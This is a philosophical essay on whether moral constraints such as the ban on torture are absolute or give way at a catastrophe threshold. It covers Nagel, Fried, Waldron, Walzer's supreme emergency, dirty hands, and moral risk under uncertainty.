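Absolutists cannot forbid every act that results in an innocent death. If a doctor has one dose of medicine and two dying patients, one of them will die whatever the doctor does, so a ban on all such acts would leave no permissible choice. Nagel therefore confines the ban to what people deliberately do to others, and giving the dose to one patient does not kill the other. The rule that nobody may commit one murder to prevent several others is based on the same distinction.

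Charles Fried, in *Heaven*, adds that if people had to answer for every evil they could prevent, they would have to spend every waking hour preventing evils and could not have lives of their own. A ban on becoming a torturer, by contrast, usually leaves them free to do other things. Gewirth also argues that if Abrams refuses the terrorists' order to torture his mother and they blow up the city, they are responsible for the deaths and he is not, because their own free choice comes between his refusal and the deaths.

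Critics deny that the line between doing and allowing matters this much morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of them think failing to prevent a death one could easily prevent is as bad as causing it. The line can also be hard to draw. Nagel imagines an air attack on a village of a hundred people, about twenty of them guerrillas. The government describes the dead civilians as a regrettable side effect. Nagel thinks the attackers clearly slaughter them, but he concedes he has no precise test for distinguishing what people do from what merely happens as a result.

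Gewirth's point doesn't apply if the danger is an asteroid or a pathogen that escaped by accident, since no wrongdoer's choice intervenes. It is also weaker for a government than for Abrams, because governments take on a duty to protect their citizens from other people's crimes.

Even if doing harm is much worse than allowing it, allowing enough harm could still be worse. Fried answers that constraints such as the ban on torture are part of the frame within which people weigh good and bad outcomes, so they are never weighed themselves. This describes absolutism clearly, but it gives someone who doubts that the frame should hold when a city is at stake little reason to accept it.

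### The separateness of persons

People often accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain, as when they visit the dentist. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that this reasoning does not justify making one person suffer so that many others benefit. Society consists only of individuals, he argued, so there is no larger person who bears the pain and later enjoys the benefit. The one who suffers has a single life and gets nothing back.

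In 1977 John Taurek drew the more radical conclusion that five deaths are not worse than one, because nobody suffers the combined loss. This would explain why a person may not kill one to save five, but it has unwelcome results in other cases. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workers and a bystander can switch it to a track with only one. Most people think that the bystander may do so. If five deaths are not worse than one, the bystander has no reason to switch the trolley, and would have no reason to avoid sending it towards the five if it were heading for the one. The result is even stranger for catastrophes, since a war that killed a billion people would be no worse than a single death.

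Most deontologists prefer a narrower principle, on which numbers count but nobody may use a person as a means without that person's consent. The bystander may switch the trolley, since saving the five doesn't require using the one worker's body, but the surgeon may not take a healthy patient's organs, since saving the five depends on using them. This matches what most people think about both cases. The principle still doesn't establish an absolute ban. It explains why gains to others cannot compensate the victim, but each person in a threatened city is also separate and has only one life to lose.

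### Torture and the rest of the law

In 2004, photographs from Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq showed American soldiers abusing prisoners, and leaked memoranda showed government lawyers narrowing the ban on torture. One memorandum, signed by Jay Bybee of the Justice Department, concluded that physical pain counts as torture only if it is as intense as the pain of organ failure, loss of bodily function or death. Bybee took this standard from health-benefit statutes that define a medical emergency. Waldron (2004) points out in *Torture and Positive Law* that Bybee misread these statutes. They mention organ damage as a possible result of leaving severe symptoms untreated, and they do not define severe pain.

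Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objects both to the line Bybee drew between torture and lesser cruelty and to the search for a precise line at all. He doubts that an interrogator has any legitimate interest in knowing how much cruelty falls just short of torture, though a driver may reasonably want to know the exact speed limit.

His main argument is that the ban on torture is a "legal archetype", a rule that stands for a larger commitment to keeping law and brutality apart. Lawyers treat the ban as settled and use it to reason about other rules. In 1952, for example, the US Supreme Court threw out evidence that police had obtained by having a suspect's stomach pumped, because the method was too close to "the rack and the screw". If the state authorized the rack, that reasoning would lose its force, and the rules against beatings and forced confessions would be harder to defend.

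Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, thought legal control could limit the harm of torture. He argued that officials would torture in an emergency anyway, so judges should issue warrants for non-lethal methods, such as a sterilized needle under the fingernails. The judge Richard Posner preferred a complete ban, with officials making rare exceptions without acknowledging them, because he expected any regular procedure to lead to overuse. Fried thinks events confirmed this worry. The Bush administration required approval at its highest levels for certain techniques in limited cases, which was stricter than requiring a magistrate's warrant, but the abuse still spread.

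This is a strong case against legalizing torture, but it doesn't show that torture is always morally wrong. According to Osiel (2012), in *Is Torture Uniquely Degrading?*, Waldron himself admits that torture may be morally defensible in the most extreme circumstances, though it should never be lawful. In *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, Mendus (2012) argues that Waldron's case for absolutism either depends on religious conviction or supports only rule utilitarianism, which would ban torture because of the consequences of allowing it. She seems right about the archetype argument, because damage to a legal system is a consequence, and a person could deeply regret it and still accept it to save a city.

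### The ticking bomb

Terrorists have hidden an atomic bomb in Chicago, and the police have caught one of them. May they torture him to find it? Writers have varied the weapon. Scheppele's *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* cites a version by Posner in which the terrorist has a suitcase full of aerosol devices loaded with smallpox. But the case always depends on several stipulations:

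- The bomb exists and will go off soon unless someone defuses it.
- The prisoner helped to plant it and knows where it is.
- Torture will make him tell the truth in time.
- Nothing else will work.
- The torture will stay confined to this one case.

Henry Shue conceded in 1978 that torture might in theory be justified on these terms, but argued that real cases do not meet them. He later took a harder line, objecting that the story leaves out the institution that competent torture would need. David Luban, a legal philosopher, similarly objected in 2005 that the story describes one desperate act, while a government has to choose a policy. To have a torturer ready for the bomb, it must train torturers and keep them in practice, and most of their prisoners will be people who might know something useful. The government must then weigh certain agony for the prisoner against some chance of learning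 something that saves lives.

The 2002 kidnapping of a boy in Germany came closer to the story than most real cases. The police had the right man, and an officer made him reveal where the boy was by threatening him with torture. But the most important assumption, that the boy was still alive, was false, and the officer could not have checked it.

Even if the stipulations rarely hold, one can still ask whether torture would be wrong if they did. Fried, who thinks it would be, criticizes opponents of torture for relying on the practical objection. He compares it to "confession and avoidance", a legal plea in which a defendant admits the allegation but offers a reason to escape liability. A person who opposes torture only because it is unlikely to work must become more willing to allow it as the odds improve. But showing that torture is justified in the perfect case does not justify anything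 governments actually do, because officials never have that much certainty. The practical objection is therefore enough to settle most policy questions, but it cannot show that absolutism is true.

Fried tests the principle by changing who is tortured. Suppose the terrorist can resist any pain but would talk if the police tortured his young child. The bomb and the number of lives at risk are the same. Anyone who approved of torturing the father but refuses to torture the child was relying partly on the father's guilt.

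The guilty father is the harder case for absolutists. Nagel's principle that hostility must be based on something about its target protects him less than it protects the child, because he planted the bomb and could end the danger by speaking. Fried therefore looks for what is wrong with torture itself. A soldier in battle kills to stop an enemy, whereas a torturer tries to overwhelm the victim's power to choose, so that pain makes him talk. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal objected that most people would rather be tortured than killed. Fried answers that torture attacks what makes someone a moral being and is a clearer case of absolute wrong than killing. This may explain why torture is a distinct kind of wrong, but Halbertal's objection still has force, because the people in Chicago would lose their power to choose along with their lives.

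### Torture on demand

The philosopher Matthew Kramer has defended absolute bans with a case in which torture would benefit its victim. Fifteen thugs break into the home of a married couple, Melvin and Miranda, and order Melvin to torture Miranda with lit cigarettes and electric shocks. If he refuses, they will torture her themselves, for longer and with worse methods. They have kept their word in earlier raids, and Miranda begs him to obey. Kramer calls this "placatory" torture, because its purpose is to appease people who demand it.

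The separateness of persons helps to explain why it is wrong to torture Abrams's mother, who would suffer for the sake of strangers. It cannot explain any wrong in Melvin's torture of Miranda, because she suffers less if he obeys the thugs. Kramer thinks her consent makes the act less grave but not legitimate, because she gives it under extreme threat. He finds that obeying is mostly in her interests, yet concludes that the torture is still wrong, largely because Melvin degrades himself and stains his marriage by becoming the thugs' instrument.

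Kramer nevertheless thinks that Melvin should do it, because Melvin also has a duty to protect his wife, and refusing her plea would be a graver wrong. He thinks the ban on placatory torture is absolute in the sense that it applies in every possible situation, so breaking it is always wrong, but it is not the weightiest duty in every situation. Melvin would owe Miranda something afterwards, though a court should acquit him.

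Gewirth and Fried use "absolute" in a stronger sense than Kramer does, because they think the agent must refuse. Kramer's view is closer to Nagel's. Nagel allows that when the reasons for breaking a ban are overwhelming and extremely certain, it may become impossible to keep it, but he denies that this makes breaking it acceptable. On his view, a person may have only wrong options. That conflicts with the common principle that people can always do what they ought to do, which Nagel is willing to give up. An official with an hour to decide may reach the same decision under this weaker absolutism as under the view that catastrophe justifies torture. The views differ over whether an official who tortures has done wrong and owes the victim amends.

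Kramer also answers a puzzle Samuel Scheffler raised about constraints. If torture is so bad, how can it be wrong to commit one act of torture that prevents several others? Scheffler thought that anyone who forbids this defeats a goal they accept. Kramer replies that deontologists want there to be no torture at all, which does not commit them to minimizing it by whatever means. This reply shows that they aren't contradicting themselves, but it doesn't explain why a person who cannot bring about a world without torture should do nothing to bring about one with less.

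### The charge of fanaticism

In 1978 Fried wrote that it seemed "fanatical" to do right even if the heavens really would fall. He has since taken this back, but many people still share the reaction. One version of the charge is that absolutists let thousands die to keep their hands clean.

Nagel thinks this charge gets the reasoning backwards. Murder can dirty a person's hands only if it is already wrong for some other reason, so the wish to keep them clean cannot be what makes it wrong. If killing were the right thing to do, the killer would lose no integrity by doing it. Any moral theory, utilitarianism included, requires people to do what is right and so to keep their hands clean in that sense. This is a good answer for most absolutists, but the charge is stronger against Kramer, because in Miranda's case he relies heavily on what the torture does to the torturer.

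The people who die may not care about the absolutist's motives, however. Fried answers that survival is not the highest value, since people risk their lives for ideals, and he asks what kind of society would be left if it tortured or massacred to save itself. Athens prospered after it destroyed the island city of Melos, but as a predator. Fried's answer has some force when a decent society could recover from the loss, but less when the danger is extinction, because then nobody survives. It also has the same problem as Patrick Henry's slogan, since a government would be making the choice for millions of others.

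Anscombe distrusted such examples. When she read her 1958 essay aloud, someone asked about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen-bomb war. She replied that it would be strange to trust people who made such a threat, and that the example allowed only two courses of action, when the government might instead pretend to agree, play for time and arrange the man's escape. This is sensible advice about blackmail, but it doesn't apply to a natural threat such as an asteroid. A religious believer can also leave the outcome to God. Fried gave his essay its title because he wanted to know whether absolutism makes sense without a heaven in which everything comes right. A secular absolutist has to accept that things may not come right.

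### Williams on the unthinkable

Bernard Williams suggested in 1973 that some situations are so monstrous that it would be insane to expect moral reasoning to produce an answer. He thought that even spending time working out what one would do in them was insane, or at best frivolous. He complained that utilitarians would have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. Nagel thinks that morality may condemn every option in such a case, whereas on Williams's view moral deliberation no longer applies to it.

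He did not say this about every terrible choice. In his best-known example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot the one. He objected that utilitarians find the answer obvious and overlook the significance of Jim doing the killing himself.

Refusing to judge a massacre by counting lives is in some ways humane, but critics regard it as an evasion. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore object that, on this view, we can no longer rely on morality and reason just when choices become hard. A minister who is told that a city will burn within the hour has to make a choice, even if it is to do nothing.

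Fried once held a similar view. In 1978 he argued that right and wrong no longer apply in a catastrophe, just as they don't apply to some trivial matters. He later saw that someone must still decide how many deaths make a catastrophe and how certain the threat has to be. Those are moral questions, so people cannot set moral reasoning aside until they have answered them. Even the difference between seven million deaths and seven million and one matters to the additional person who would die.

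## Can a moral rule bind until catastrophe threatens and then give way?

Threshold deontologists hold that moral constraints bind until the harm of keeping them is great enough. They would forbid a surgeon to kill one patient for organs that five others need, but would let an official kill one innocent person to save a city. They therefore have to say how many deaths make a catastrophe, a question Fried came to see he could not avoid. They also have to say what an official who kills past the threshold still owes the victim.

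In a 1974 footnote, Nozick raised the question of whether rights, which he had described as constraints on what people may do to one another, give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but he wrote that he hoped largely to avoid it. Michael Moore answered it in a 1989 article on torture. According to *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000), Moore held that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps required, if the number is large enough. Moore set this threshold very high. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) quotes his view that almost all, and perhaps all, of the decisions facing an interrogator in Israel's General Security Service would fall below it. If so, his position would differ little in practice from a complete ban.

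### Fixed and sliding thresholds

Let n be the number of innocent people that an act would save, and T the threshold. In the simplest version, breaking a constraint is wrong if n < T and permissible if n ≥ T. If T is 1,000, an official may not torture an innocent prisoner to save 999 people, but may do so to save 1,000. (Whether n counts only people who would certainly die, or an expected number, is a separate question.)

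The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a threshold fixed if it is the same for every constraint, however serious. A fixed threshold is hard to defend because it treats the constraint against lying the same as the constraint against killing. If both give way only when at least 1,000 lives would be saved, nobody may lie to save 999. A threshold low enough to allow a lie that saves one life would also allow killing one person to save another.

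A sliding threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong. Let w be that gravity, with killing one innocent person set at 1, and let T be the number of lives that must be at stake before the wrong is permissible. One possible rule is T = 1,000w. A serious assault with a gravity of 0.05 would then be permissible to save 50 people, and a lie with a gravity of 0.0005 would be permissible to save one. The figures are invented, and T need not rise in a straight line, but some rule of this kind fits ordinary judgments much better than a fixed threshold does. It also suits a debate that covers both torture and privacy, since the danger that justifies reading someone's letters could be far smaller than the danger that justifies killing them.

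The fixed version has a further problem if ordinary consequentialist reasoning takes over once the threshold is reached. An official could then kill 999 innocent people to save 1,000, because one more person would survive than if the official did nothing, but could not kill even one to save 999. The sliding rule avoids this because, under it, killing 999 people is a much graver wrong than killing one and would require saving 999,000.

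### Why 1,000 and not 900?

Both versions need a number, and critics doubt that anyone can justify one. The philosopher Anthony Ellis imagined hijackers who will blow up a plane carrying 400 people unless the authorities murder someone. Threshold deontologists agree that murdering one person to save one other is wrong, and most would say that murdering one to save 400 is right, so their answer must change somewhere in between. Ellis argued that any point they choose will be arbitrary. They hold that murder is wrong in itself, but the case for committing it rests entirely on its results, and he saw no common scale for comparing the two.

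One reply to the demand for an exact threshold is that the threshold is vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. Similarly, the lack of an exact number doesn't show that saving two people and saving a million justify the same things. Lesser wrongs raise the same problem. Anyone who thinks a good enough reason can justify breaking a promise will also struggle to say exactly how good it must be. This seems a fair answer to that demand, but it doesn't explain why numbers should begin to matter at all if they don't matter in the surgeon's case.

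Cook replaces the single threshold with a range. With between 50 and 100 lives at stake, for example, an official might be free either to kill or to refuse. Killing would be forbidden below that range and required above it. One additional life would then never change killing from forbidden to required. But a critic can still ask why each end of the range lies where it does.

Cook proposes that researchers present people with many invented cases to find the point at which people, on average, become unsure whether to break the constraint and the point at which they become sure they should. Each culture would have its own range between these points, and Cook doubts that any one range is correct for everybody. Ellis had already objected that people must be able to judge their own group's morality. Larry Alexander has written that even if almost everyone agreed on a threshold of 56, he would want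 to know why that intuition should settle the matter. Cook replies that threshold deontology is meant to organize common moral judgments and can take them for granted.

This makes the number less arbitrary, but it has serious drawbacks. A survey can show what people believe without giving someone who doubts the belief any reason to share it. The method is also least reliable when a society most needs it. If a terrorist attack frightened people into accepting torture to save ten lives, the average would fall, and so would Cook's threshold. Cook says that thresholds are open to revision as people become better informed and reflect more deeply, but they could also change because people are afraid.

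### One life short

Suppose a rule against killing innocent people gives way once 1,000 people are in danger, and 999 are in danger now. Officials could save them by killing one innocent bystander, but the rule forbids it. If the officials push one more person into danger, the total reaches 1,000, and they may kill the bystander to save everyone else. The rule would then give officials a reason to endanger someone, even though it is meant to protect people.

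Alexander's own version uses a threshold of 100 lives for torture. A terrorist has hidden a bomb among 99 hostages. The police are holding his innocent mother and believe he will give in if they torture her. Nearby is a man in a wheelchair who would survive the blast but might be injured. The police lure him closer, so that he becomes the hundredth person the bomb would kill. They then torture the mother, and her son reveals where the bomb is. The man in the wheelchair may even have gained, because he escapes the injury he risked before.

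Cook replies that luring the man was wrong in itself. The police used him as a means of making torture permissible, and 100 lives are only just enough to justify the torture, not the luring as well. A simpler rule would also work, excluding from the count anyone the police endangered in order to raise it. Both answers stop officials from manufacturing an emergency. But if the man happens to wheel himself into range, his arrival is still, strangely, good news for the other 99, who would otherwise have died. A vague threshold makes such cases less stark, since one more person would seldom determine whether torture is permissible.

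In another of Alexander's cases, the terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, which is below the threshold. If the police must stop, they have tortured her to save a single person. Cook thinks they should continue, because the torture is justified from start to finish by the fact that it will save all 100. On this view, if the terrorist stops talking after revealing 50 locations, the torture was never permissible.

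Under this answer, the police could learn only afterwards whether they had been allowed to begin, though a defender could fix this by judging them on what they reasonably expected at the start. A second problem arises when one hostage is left. The other 99 are already safe, so the police would be inflicting more pain on an innocent woman to save one life, which the threshold was supposed to prevent.

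### Consequentialism with a heavier weight?

Some critics think threshold deontologists have become consequentialists without admitting it. Suppose a consequentialist counts every death as 1, but a killing she commits herself as 1,000. She will kill one person to save others only if she saves more than 1,000. A threshold deontologist whose threshold is 1,000 would reach almost exactly the same verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a consequentialist may always be able to match the sliding version in this way, a point it credits to Amartya Sen.

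The two theories can still give different verdicts. Imagine that a woman will kill two people next year unless she kills one today. If each of her killings counts as 1,000 deaths, she should kill today, because 1,000 is less than 2,000. A threshold deontologist would forbid it, since two lives are far too few to meet the threshold. A consequentialist could reach the same verdict by giving extra weight to what the woman does now. Enough adjustments of this kind could probably match any set of verdicts, but then we learn little from the match about why the acts are right or wrong.

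Saul Smilansky similarly conceded that punishing an innocent person to stop terrorists from destroying a city may be the right decision, but objected that nobody can make it as a deontologist. He would call people who make it pluralists, because they care about both constraints and consequences. Cook answers that constraints come first in the theory, since they govern nearly all of life and give way only to disaster. This is partly a disagreement about labels, but the more serious question is whether anything is left of the constraint once it has given way.

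### What the victim is still owed

Alexander argues that nothing about a particular threshold of harm explains why a moral rule should stop binding there. The rule forbids using an innocent person as a resource for others, yet he says people become such resources once the threatened harm passes the threshold.

Johnson (2019) answers with two cases in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to charity. Janik saves 10,001 people from a bomb, but the only way to switch it off is to remove a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, which kills him. Both do what morality requires, and each saves a net 10,000 lives. We admire Claudia if she is delighted and proud, but we think something is wrong with Janik if he feels the same. He ought to hesitate, mourn, and find a way to honour the person he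 killed.

Johnson calls the fitting emotion "tragic-remorse", a term from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze. Janik should not feel ordinary remorse, which implies that he should have done something else, because he was right to kill. Nor should he feel mere regret, which any onlooker could feel, because he chose to kill. Because tragic-remorse is fitting, Johnson concludes that the constraint still applies after it has been overridden. Cook holds a similar view but would say that the killing remains partly wrong, whereas Johnson denies that it is wrong at all. On either view, Janik may owe reparations, which nobody would ask of Claudia.

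Johnson's argument cannot rest on feelings alone, since a person may feel terrible about something that wronged nobody. She also needs to explain why respect for persons should ever permit the killing. She answers that the 10,001 are persons too, and that respecting them means giving them a real place in Janik's deliberation. She argues that if no number of them could change his decision, it is insincere to say he has taken them into account. She expects that only a high number would change it, because deontologists generally think doing harm is much worse than allowing it.

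An absolutist can fairly reply that Janik might take the 10,001 into account in many other ways. He could evacuate the city, risk his own life or spend every dollar the government has. People can still count for something even if there is one thing he will not do for them. Still, Johnson gives a reason drawn from deontology itself for thinking that a threshold exists, which the appeal to vagueness did not. She doesn't claim that this reason gives the number, which she would find by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit.

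### Was the exception there all along?

A specificationist would say instead that Janik obeyed the rule, because it always included an exception. On this view, the full rule is something like "do not kill the innocent unless this is the only way to save 1,000 people".

One advantage of this account is that duties no longer conflict, because each contains its own exceptions and priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds in its favor that criminal law already needs finely divided wrongs to match punishments to them. But the account faces the objections of Feinberg and Thomson, and it also keeps every difficulty about the number, since "unless 1,000 lives are at stake" raises the same question as T = 1,000.

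The two accounts can agree about which acts are permissible and still disagree about what is owed afterwards, as in Thomson's example of the pie. Self-defence is plausibly a built-in exception, so someone who kills a murderous attacker owes the attacker's estate nothing. If catastrophe is a built-in exception too, Janik owes the bystander's family nothing either. This seems wrong, because the bystander did nothing to lose the protection that the attacker lost. The difference is a good reason to say catastrophe overrides the constraint, and to keep built-in exceptions for cases in which the victim has no complaint.

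### Supreme emergency

The best-known application of a threshold comes from the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer defends the rule that soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians, however useful it would be. He allows one exemption, which he calls supreme emergency. According to Sandin's *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (2008), the exemption applies only if the danger is imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Ordinary defeat does not qualify. In a later essay, Walzer describes a threat to a community's deepest values and collective survival, so catastrophe here means the destruction of a political community and its way of life.

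Walzer's main example is Britain after France fell in June 1940. Britain had no army on the Continent, and bombers were almost its only means of attacking Germany. At night they could not hit anything much smaller than a city. A government study in August 1941 found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Walzer thinks, "not without hesitation and worry", that Britain could justifiably bomb German cities deliberately in this period, because a Nazi victory was close and would have been immeasurably awful.

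Walzer's standard could justify bombing German civilians only while Britain was in danger of defeat, and that danger had passed by the end of 1941, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany. Yet the British government made the morale of German civilians the main target in February 1942, and the deadliest raids came later. The bombing of Hamburg in 1943 killed tens of thousands of people, and the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 killed about 25,000. By Walzer's standard, most of the civilians who died in the campaign were killed without justification. The justification for even the early raids is doubtful, because bombers that could seldom find their targets had little prospect of preventing a defeat.

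Rawls accepted the exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) and dated it much as Walzer did. He thought it lasted at least until the Soviet Union had survived the first German assault in 1941, and possibly until the German surrender at Stalingrad in early 1943, but he considered the bombing of Dresden clearly too late. He and Walzer differ mainly over what must be at stake. Rawls stressed that Nazism threatened civilized life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy. Walzer extends the exemption to threats against a single people, because he ranks the survival and freedom of political communities among the highest values of international society. A small country facing annihilation by a neighbour would therefore qualify more easily under Walzer's account.

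Walzer's view also has a threshold, but unlike Moore's, it depends little on the number of lives at stake. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, illustrates this with an example based on Daniel Statman's work. A large, evil state is about to exterminate a small, decent one. The small state can save itself only by using weapons of mass destruction that would kill more innocent people than they saved. The exemption, as usually understood, permits their use. If so, the threshold isn't simply the point where saving lives takes priority over respecting rights.

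### Does the exemption survive its critics?

Statman proposed that self-defence would better explain the indifference to numbers, since a person may kill ten guilty attackers to save one life. But he concluded that this explanation fails too. A German street cleaner belonged to the threatening country but may not have been responsible for the threat, and German children certainly were not responsible. Self-defence does not permit killing them, so Statman thought the exemption had no moral basis.

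Benbaji tries to rescue it by changing what counts as the greater evil. Some murderers kill because they believe their victims have no moral worth, and they think the killing does good. Benbaji argues that such murders are worse than others because of the contempt they express. A state that prevents them may therefore have chosen the lesser evil even if it kills more people than the murderers would have. This contempt did make the Nazis' crimes worse, but it is much harder to accept that it should decide who dies, because the children killed by the small state's weapons would lose just as much as the children those weapons saved.

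Christopher Toner asked why, if a community may kill innocent people to avoid destruction, an individual may not do the same. Walzer holds that a man whose life is in danger can attack his attackers but cannot kill a bystander to save himself. Toner argued that any sound defence of the exemption for communities would also cover individuals, and he expected many people to find that unacceptable.

Walzer's reply depends on the special value of a community, which links the dead, the living and the unborn in one way of life. Losing it, he writes, would be "moral as well as physical extinction". Sandin doubts this, because communities have often disappeared without morality disappearing too. He also imagines a measure that saves one small community by killing people there and in other communities, for example everyone above a certain age. It kills far more people than the original threat would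 have, but no community ends. If communities are what matter, the measure seems permitted. Walzer therefore seems to need to count lives after all, at least as a limit on what a community may do to others.

Some critics would keep the exemption but narrow it. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds Walzer's version too vague and too permissive. He proposes replacing supreme emergency with "moral disaster", meaning the extermination of a whole people or its expulsion from its land. The ban on deliberately killing civilians would then be almost absolute. Primoratz believes no argument justified any part of the British bombing campaign. His version gives political leaders less room to describe an ordinary defeat as the end of civilization, though they could still exaggerate a threat of genocide.

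Walzer reserves the supreme emergency exemption for leaders who kill innocent people intentionally. Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to proceed with a war that they foresee will kill innocent people, as nearly every war does. Someone who thinks that intending a death is much worse than foreseeing it will disagree. Neu's point is still a problem for Walzer, because a general who raids a factory expecting to kill 500 people nearby imposes the same loss on them as if he had raided their homes.

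### Emergencies without an enemy

All these cases involve an aggressor, but many of the dangers that Joy, Bostrom and Mittiga fear do not. Sandin tests the exemption on a pandemic case in which poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that a new and extremely deadly flu virus is emerging among them. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. The only way to prevent the near-eradication of another community is to isolate the farmers or force them to take drugs that will kill some of them.

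Sandin thinks that Walzer's reasoning could extend to this case, because a virus can destroy a community as surely as an army can. The self-defence reading could not be extended in this way. Statman observes that supreme emergency arguments usually concern what people may do to members of a threatening group, and Benbaji gives the example of an asteroid heading for New York, which the United States may not redirect to Libya. The farmers are innocent too, but unlike the Libyans they are the source of the danger. That may be enough to justify isolating them, which is far milder than bombing them, and the sliding threshold allows for this difference.

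Sandin nevertheless urges great caution about the whole argument. Walzer lets a threatened community do whatever is necessary as long as it does not cause a worse disaster. Emergencies are rushed and confused, so officials are less able than usual to tell whether they are meeting that condition.

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, suggests that Walzer was thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make the laws of war workable have failed, and that he never meant to amend those laws. This reading would explain why he offers so few tests for officials to apply. It also avoids the problem that every side in a war could claim the exemption if it were written into law.

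### Dirty hands

Walzer insists that the rights of the people killed are "still standing" when a leader overrides them. He therefore rejects the idea that the moral rule contains an exception for catastrophe. In his view, the leader has done what had to be done and is also guilty. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces it back to Machiavelli.

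The modern debate began when Walzer, in *Political Action* (1973), described a politician who wins office on a promise to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and the police have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the politician may have been right to give the order, but that he ought to feel guilty afterwards and would be a worse man if he did not. Walzer also thinks voters should want someone in office who will do such a thing when it is necessary and who knows that it is a crime.

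R. B. Brandt, a utilitarian, argued that no one could face a choice between two wrongs, because moral rules and calculation would always show which option was right. On this view, the politician who chose correctly has no reason to feel guilty, though his guilt may be useful if it makes him slower to torture next time. Walzer found this account of guilt unconvincing, because a person feels guilty when he believes he has done wrong, and would stop if he became convinced that the guilt was only a useful habit.

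The philosopher Brian Orend goes further than Walzer. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, reports Orend's view that a supreme emergency is a moral tragedy in which every choice is seriously wrong. Orend thinks a threatened country will fight to survive regardless of morality, so he offers it rules of prudence, such as using terrible measures only as a last resort and announcing them publicly. Sandin replies that these are actually moral rules. For example, announcing a quarantine in advance might be honest, but it would be imprudent if it gave infected people time to flee.

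A leader who is guilty of wrongdoing should have to answer for it. Walzer admired the assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill for a cause they believe in and accept execution as the price. He admitted that politicians seldom face such punishment. The state has little interest in punishing people who break moral rules on its behalf.

Walzer later found a partial substitute in the treatment of Arthur Harris, who led the British bombing campaign from February 1942. Britain celebrated its fighter pilots after the war but treated Harris and his crews much more coolly. Walzer saw this as a way for a nation to dishonour people who had killed the innocent on its behalf. The example is a poor one because Harris took command when the emergency, by Walzer's account, was already passing, so most of what he did was simply wrong. The ministers who had approved the policy also kept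 their honours.

It would be better to answer for such a decision openly and in a way that benefits the victims. A government that had forcibly isolated Sandin's farmers could publish its reasons, submit to an independent inquiry and compensate the families of those who died. Private anguish does none of this, and it may even make the next order easier to give if a leader comes to see suffering over a decision as proof of having made it responsibly.

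## Is a small chance of catastrophe enough?

In this section, catastrophe means human extinction or something close to it, unless a case specifies otherwise. Johnson's Janik knows that 10,001 people will die unless he kills the bystander. Governments worried about an engineered pathogen or an untested technology are seldom so certain. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that something will kill all eight billion people alive, and that officials could remove it by killing one innocent person. Removing that chance would save 8,000 lives in expectation (eight billion divided by a million). The officials may kill the person if the constraint against killing stops applying at 1,000 expected deaths, but not if it stops applying only when 1,000 deaths are likely, because almost certainly nobody would have died.

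Neither test is satisfactory. A 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, yet it would carry no weight under a test that requires extinction to be more likely than not. The result of that test also depends on how officials group the dangers. If each of 100 laboratories independently has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a deadly pathogen, no single laboratory is likely to do so, but the chance that at least one will is about 63 per cent.

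Counting expected deaths has the opposite fault. With eight billion lives at stake, an official who lowers the risk of extinction by one in eight million prevents 1,000 expected deaths. Nobody can measure a risk that finely, so nobody could refute an official who claimed such a reduction.

### How sure must an absolutist be?

Absolutists don't need to count expected deaths, because no number would change their answer. They still have to say what to do when they are unsure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Anscombe held that a court must never knowingly punish an innocent person, but courts are never quite certain of guilt. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules an absolutist might adopt:

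- An act is forbidden if there is any chance at all that it is of the forbidden kind. Courts could then punish nobody.
- An act is forbidden only if it is certain to be of that kind. The ban would almost never apply, and a court could jail someone who was very probably innocent if the benefits were large enough.
- An act is forbidden if the chance that it is of that kind exceeds some limit, such as 5 per cent.

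The last rule has a problem when two acts are combined. Suppose officials may act against a person only if they are at least 95 per cent sure that the person is guilty, and they have two unconnected suspects, each 96 per cent likely to be guilty. They may act against either one. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent, so acting against both carries a risk of about 8 per cent of harming an innocent person, which the rule seems to forbid.

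Jackson and Smith (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case that Tarsney (2018) restates in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a sniper can stop them. The sniper may kill a deliberate murderer but not someone who is unaware of the danger, and cannot be sure which either skier is. If the risk of error is just below the limit for each skier, the sniper may shoot both separately. But if a single bullet could kill both, firing it looks like one act with a risk above the limit. It would be odd if the sniper were allowed to save all twenty people only by using a second bullet.

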